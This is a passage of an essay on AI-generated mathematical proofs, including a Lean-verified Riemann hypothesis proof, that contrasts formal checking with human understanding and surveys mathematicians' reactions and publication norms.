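Understanding a proof takes separate work from checking it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* points out that convincing people of a result and explaining it used to be the same act, since only someone who followed a proof could check it. With Lean, a proof can be checked without explaining the result to anyone. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², because this holds for n = 1 and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². Lean accepts this argument. A picture adds to it by showing that an L-shaped strip of 2n + 1 small squares along two sides of an n × n square completes the next square. Someone who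 has seen the picture may try the same thing with a cube, and find that the layers contain 1, 7 and 19 small cubes, which add up to 3³ = 27. Lean can check the proof without the picture, so faster checking doesn't provide this kind of understanding.

Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas might apply elsewhere. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult "to really extract any human understanding" from it. Tristan Buckmaster hoped that deeper insight into the problem would provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, and possibly better models of turbulence, but knowing that some smooth force can make the equations break down doesn't provide those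 tools.

### Henry Cohn on technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the work that a quick, messy solution leaves for later. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) applies the term to proofs.

Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated. People who bring a question to a mathematician often haven't asked the one whose answer would help them most, and an answer alone won't reveal this. People also can't acquire deep understanding passively. Writing up a discovery in a useful form takes a lot of work, and the rest of the community has to do even more to master it. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, he says, other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully, so it hasn't had the influence one would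 hope for.

Cohn describes lists of open problems as invitations. Someone who takes up a problem benefits from other people's guidance and in return helps them understand the solution. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem Cohn had worked on for years, the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her proof gave him new work. About a week later, they and three colleagues had extended her method to 24 dimensions.

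In his view, current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. They often produce "math slop", which can be correct and contain new ideas but is full of needless complications. People also produce slop at an early stage, but they try to clean it up. When an AI company doesn't, someone else has to, and they get less credit than the solver.

Other mathematicians agree that checking and explaining proofs earn little credit. Tao said in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that nobody gets a medal for peer review (Plus Magazine, 2026). Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that among mathematicians, "expository work counts negative".

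The argument is strongest for results whose ideas other people want to use. Little is lost if a routine answer to a neglected question is never cleaned up. The debt also depends on how badly AI models write, and Cohn limits his claim to current models. He also expects the rules about credit to change, perhaps quickly.

### Digested and undigested proofs

On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. Torres summarises the ranking:

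| Result | What readers had |
|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity | A readable proof |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | A readable but incomplete proof |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

This scale doesn't measure how certain a proof is. The Riemann proof is the least understood of the three, but within a day it had passed several independent checkers. The Navier–Stokes paper explains its ideas in 79 pages, but Hindustan Times reported that its proof depended on a numerical certificate that had not yet been released.

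Readers also need unusual preparation to understand the Riemann proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A reader who knows only part of that work will need help even with a well-written account.

### The Fields medallists' statement

Four days before Cohn's essay appeared, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a joint statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified those ideas until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. Solving the problem was "only a tool and proxy" for this understanding. AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, and their systems can now solve them without the understanding that used to come with a solution.

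The medallists also worry about students, because supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and a student gains little from a problem that a model has just solved. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce solutions without taking time to explain them properly or credit earlier work. But they also think AI could improve mathematical research, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. In their statement, they call for urgent action but don't propose a particular rule.

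More than 7,000 people had signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Tao went further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, calling more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

Solving a famous problem was probably never quite as reliable a sign of new ideas as the medallists suggest. Adamczewski and Bloom think even some famously difficult Erdős problems may have needed only a small change to known methods. Solving one was still a useful sign, because people who spent years on a problem usually learned a lot along the way, but a model can now solve it without anyone having spent those years.

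Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the meanings of "understanding" and even "proof" have changed before. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He suggests that interpreting an AI proof may also take "a village of mathematicians".

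Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but the comparison is fair up to a point. Perhaps nobody understood the whole classification, but the mathematicians who wrote it presumably understood their own parts. The village had to start from nothing on the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out.

### Whether an unread proof counts

De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists in thinking that an argument must be intelligible and shareable to serve as a proof, so that readers don't have to take it on trust. They concede that mathematicians rely on one another outside their own areas, and that ordinary written proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation of why such proofs still work is that someone could, in principle, formalize them, which treats readable proofs as approximations of an ideal formal proof. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that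 the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

This is a good reason to deny that 17 million lines of Lean explain the Riemann hypothesis, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Most people who accept the result rely on other people's reports that the code passed, just as a number theorist relies on other people when citing a long paper from another field. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the Lean check, while learning another field takes years.

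Mathematicians' reactions differed partly because some were judging whether the proof was correct and others whether it explained why the result is true. Even before the official certificate, Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

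A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π),

where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard estimate of it, roughly the area under the curve 1/ln t. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. It is off by 130, well within the permitted 550. For x = 10²⁰, the inequality guarantees that the estimate is correct to within one part in 100 million. People who need this guarantee can now drop the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they don't need to know why it is true.

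### The first explanations of the Riemann proof

The simplification that Alpöge had predicted arrived within five days. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to make two shorter versions of the code, which they published on 25 November. One is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need 11 weeks to read the compact version and almost 48 years to read the original. Michael Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland both checked the compact version with software and found no errors.

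Formal proofs are well suited to this sort of editing because Lean can recheck a shortened proof after every change, whereas someone who cuts a passage from a written proof may remove something essential without noticing. The result is still code, though, and someone has to extract the ideas from it.

Rubinstein has begun to do this with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version of his account, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack a readable proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he explains the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct highly divisible objects and compare their divisibility with a limit on their size.

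A simple case shows how this can lead to a bound. Suppose a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 is divisible by (x − a)⁵ for each of N different numbers a. Then it is divisible by the product of these factors, which has degree 5N, so N is at most 20. Alpöge built on Stepanov's method, which counts the solutions of equations in much the same way. The purpose of digestion is to let mathematicians recognise such patterns and try them on other problems.

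Two longer accounts follow the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. The rh-lean-roadmap project published one of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared one of 1,155. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has yet reviewed either fully and independently. Like the Navier–Stokes manuscript, an explanation written by AI may contain mistakes, even when the theorem is certain, so readers must again do some of the checking. But a reader who doubts a step can look for the corresponding Lean code if the account follows the code closely.

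On 29 November the company Axiom announced that it had used the method to extend the proof to some Dedekind zeta functions, which generalize the zeta function to larger number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that Axiom's code compiles and assumes three outside theorems as axioms. Nobody has yet confirmed that those axioms match the published theorems. If they do, Axiom successfully reused the method nine days after its release, before a complete and reviewed explanation existed. That would be evidence against the idea that a proof is useless until people have understood it, although Axiom also relies on AI to do mathematics.

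None of this measures how many people now understand the proof. Scott Aaronson expected that distilling its ideas would take years. Judging by the first ten days, that seems a little pessimistic for the main idea, but a version that a graduate student could learn may still take that long.

### What authors have to provide

Publication rules decide how much of the checking and understanding authors must do themselves. In January 2023 the preprint server arXiv announced that authors who use language models are fully responsible for their papers' contents, including any mistakes, and should not list a model as an author. The policy doesn't require authors to understand the proofs they submit.

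The guidelines in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, from June 2026, include "affirm the humanity of authorship" and "adhere to principles of open science", as De Toffoli and Duede note. The declaration also criticises AI companies for using published research without consent and bypassing peer review, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) writes that he and his co-authors were responding to publicity that distorts the purpose of mathematics, which is mainly to expand human understanding.

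The International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing officially supports the declaration. In remarks published by the University of Edinburgh, the committee's chair, Ilka Agricola, said that AI offers "fantastic possibilities" as a research assistant but that most of what is happening is "a total mess". The committee's support may influence journals, but the declaration is a set of professional guidelines, which a company can ignore when it posts results on its own website.

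Tao has suggested a stricter rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about it. Under this rule, a proof that no person can explain would be incomplete even after formal verification. Alpöge could not have met this standard in November. Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first.

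Tao's rule makes sense for journals, because it requires authors to do some of the work of digesting a proof before they ask a referee to spend time on it. It is less convincing as a reason to keep a certified proof private. If Alpöge had waited until he understood every part, Rubinstein and Naskręcki could not have started explaining it, and other mathematicians might have spent that time trying to prove something already known. He could have released the code and described it as a certified result without an explanation.

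Tao has proposed keeping such results separate, in automatically generated libraries of rough proofs that people would refine into better ones (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). Referees would not have to judge the rough proofs as finished papers, but refining them would still require people with the time and a reason to do it. In late November Tao complained that AI companies treat their proofs as "toxic waste" and do only "some minimal cleanup" (Faisal 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*). OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on its October results, which would shift a little of the cleanup back to the company that made it necessary.
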